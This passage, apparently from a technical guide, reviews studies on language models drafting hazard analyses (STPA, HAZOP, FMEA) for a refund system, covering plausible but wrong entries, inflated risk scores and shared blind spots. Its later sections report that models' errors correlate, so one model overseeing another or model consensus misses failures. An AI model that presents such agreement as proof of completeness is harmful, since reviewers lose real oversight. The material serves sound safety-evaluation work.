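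The paper derives 29 principles for such tools, 21 about the content of an analysis and eight about the machinery around it. It then tests whether language models arrive at the same principles when they analyse the tool. The stronger pair of models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, covered 18 of the 21 content principles and all eight machinery principles. The weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, covered 12 of the content principles and three of the machinery principles. The paper concludes that the limiting factor is the models' ability.

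That conclusion is uncertain because it rests on a keyword search. When the researchers gave a longer description of the same tool, with no new components, the score on the eight principles rose from three to eight. The keywords do distinguish AI tools from an emergency brake, whose analyses almost never matched them. But no safety engineers scored the analyses, and a language model's judgments of them agreed only moderately with the keyword search.

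The drafting model's instructions made a clearer difference. On 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as invented safety standards, the 21 specific principles raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. Teams should therefore give the model specific rules, such as requiring every safety constraint to contain a testable condition.

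### Wrong entries and inconsistent scores

A language model's draft can resemble an expert's work and still be mostly wrong. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four language models write HAZOP worksheets from the same diagram of an industrial plant. All four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios made sense.

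Reviewing wrong entries can use up the time that drafting with software saves. If a model writes 300 entries and each takes two minutes to check, the review takes ten hours, about as long as a manual analysis of one part of the text-to-image product. Review time also depends on the model, since the five models in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* averaged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system with the same instructions and settings. Without an expert's list for comparison, nobody can tell whether the longer drafts covered more hazards or just gave reviewers more to read.

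The best evidence that language models can find failure modes that experts miss comes from FMEA. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, analysed software that plans radiotherapy automatically. Experts had already studied it twice, and one study listed 290 failure modes. Four language models suggested 190, of which 79 were new and relevant. The most serious was that staff skip a quality check because they assume the software has already done it. Two clinics that use the software agreed that staff could become complacent in this way, though they had safeguards against it.

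The same study shows why a team shouldn't let a model rank its tests. The models' average risk priority number was 110, compared with 36 from the experts. Part of the gap came from the procedure, because the study kept the higher score when two models suggested the same failure mode. But the models also ranked the entries differently from the experts, with agreement of 0.53 on a scale where chance would give 0.5. Scoring every entry too high would do little harm to a ranking, but the models' ranking would have sent testers to different faults.

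Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026) report better scores for car systems in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*. The models' ratings of severity, occurrence and detection were 70% to 90% accurate against an expert-validated reference, but the models couldn't reliably propose new ways to detect failures. Because the results differ so much between studies, the refund team should let a model suggest failure modes, but the team should do the ratings itself.

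### Blind spots shared with the product

People reviewing the draft may never notice a missing entry, though they can delete a wrong one. Suppose the policy allows refunds for 30 days after delivery, but the planner counts from the purchase date. If the model that drafts the analysis makes the same mistake, the draft won't list it and nobody will test for it.

Using a different model for the draft helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A stronger drafting model could therefore write better entries but share more blind spots with a strong planner. These studies didn't examine hazard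 analyses, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

Independent drafts from several models can recover entries that one model left out by chance, but agreement between them is weak evidence that the list is complete. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that shared errors make consensus among language-model judges look more reliable than it is. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge.

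Drafts are also hard to compare. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* at first reported total disagreement between models because they gave the same controllers different names. Matching by shared words worked better, but its match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a comparison by meaning. A team that used word matching for a capture-recapture estimate would greatly overestimate the number of missing failure modes.

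Expert review works better if the experts write their own list first. If they start from the model's draft, they will mostly correct its entries, whereas a separate list can show what the draft omits. If the customer service staff have already written a list for a capture-recapture estimate, the team could start from that list and use a model to extend it.

The random campaign is another check, and it found the overnight job that resent refunds. But it may not expose a misread policy if the person or model that wrote the oracle misread the policy too, so someone who knows the shop's rules should work out the correct outcome for each test order by hand.

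A team can run a small pilot to find out whether drafting with a model is worthwhile. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies new to STPA start with a narrow pilot and track its cost and the number and severity of the new loss scenarios it finds. The refund team could do the same with a model's draft by recording the hours spent on review and counting the failures that only the model had listed and that injection confirmed.
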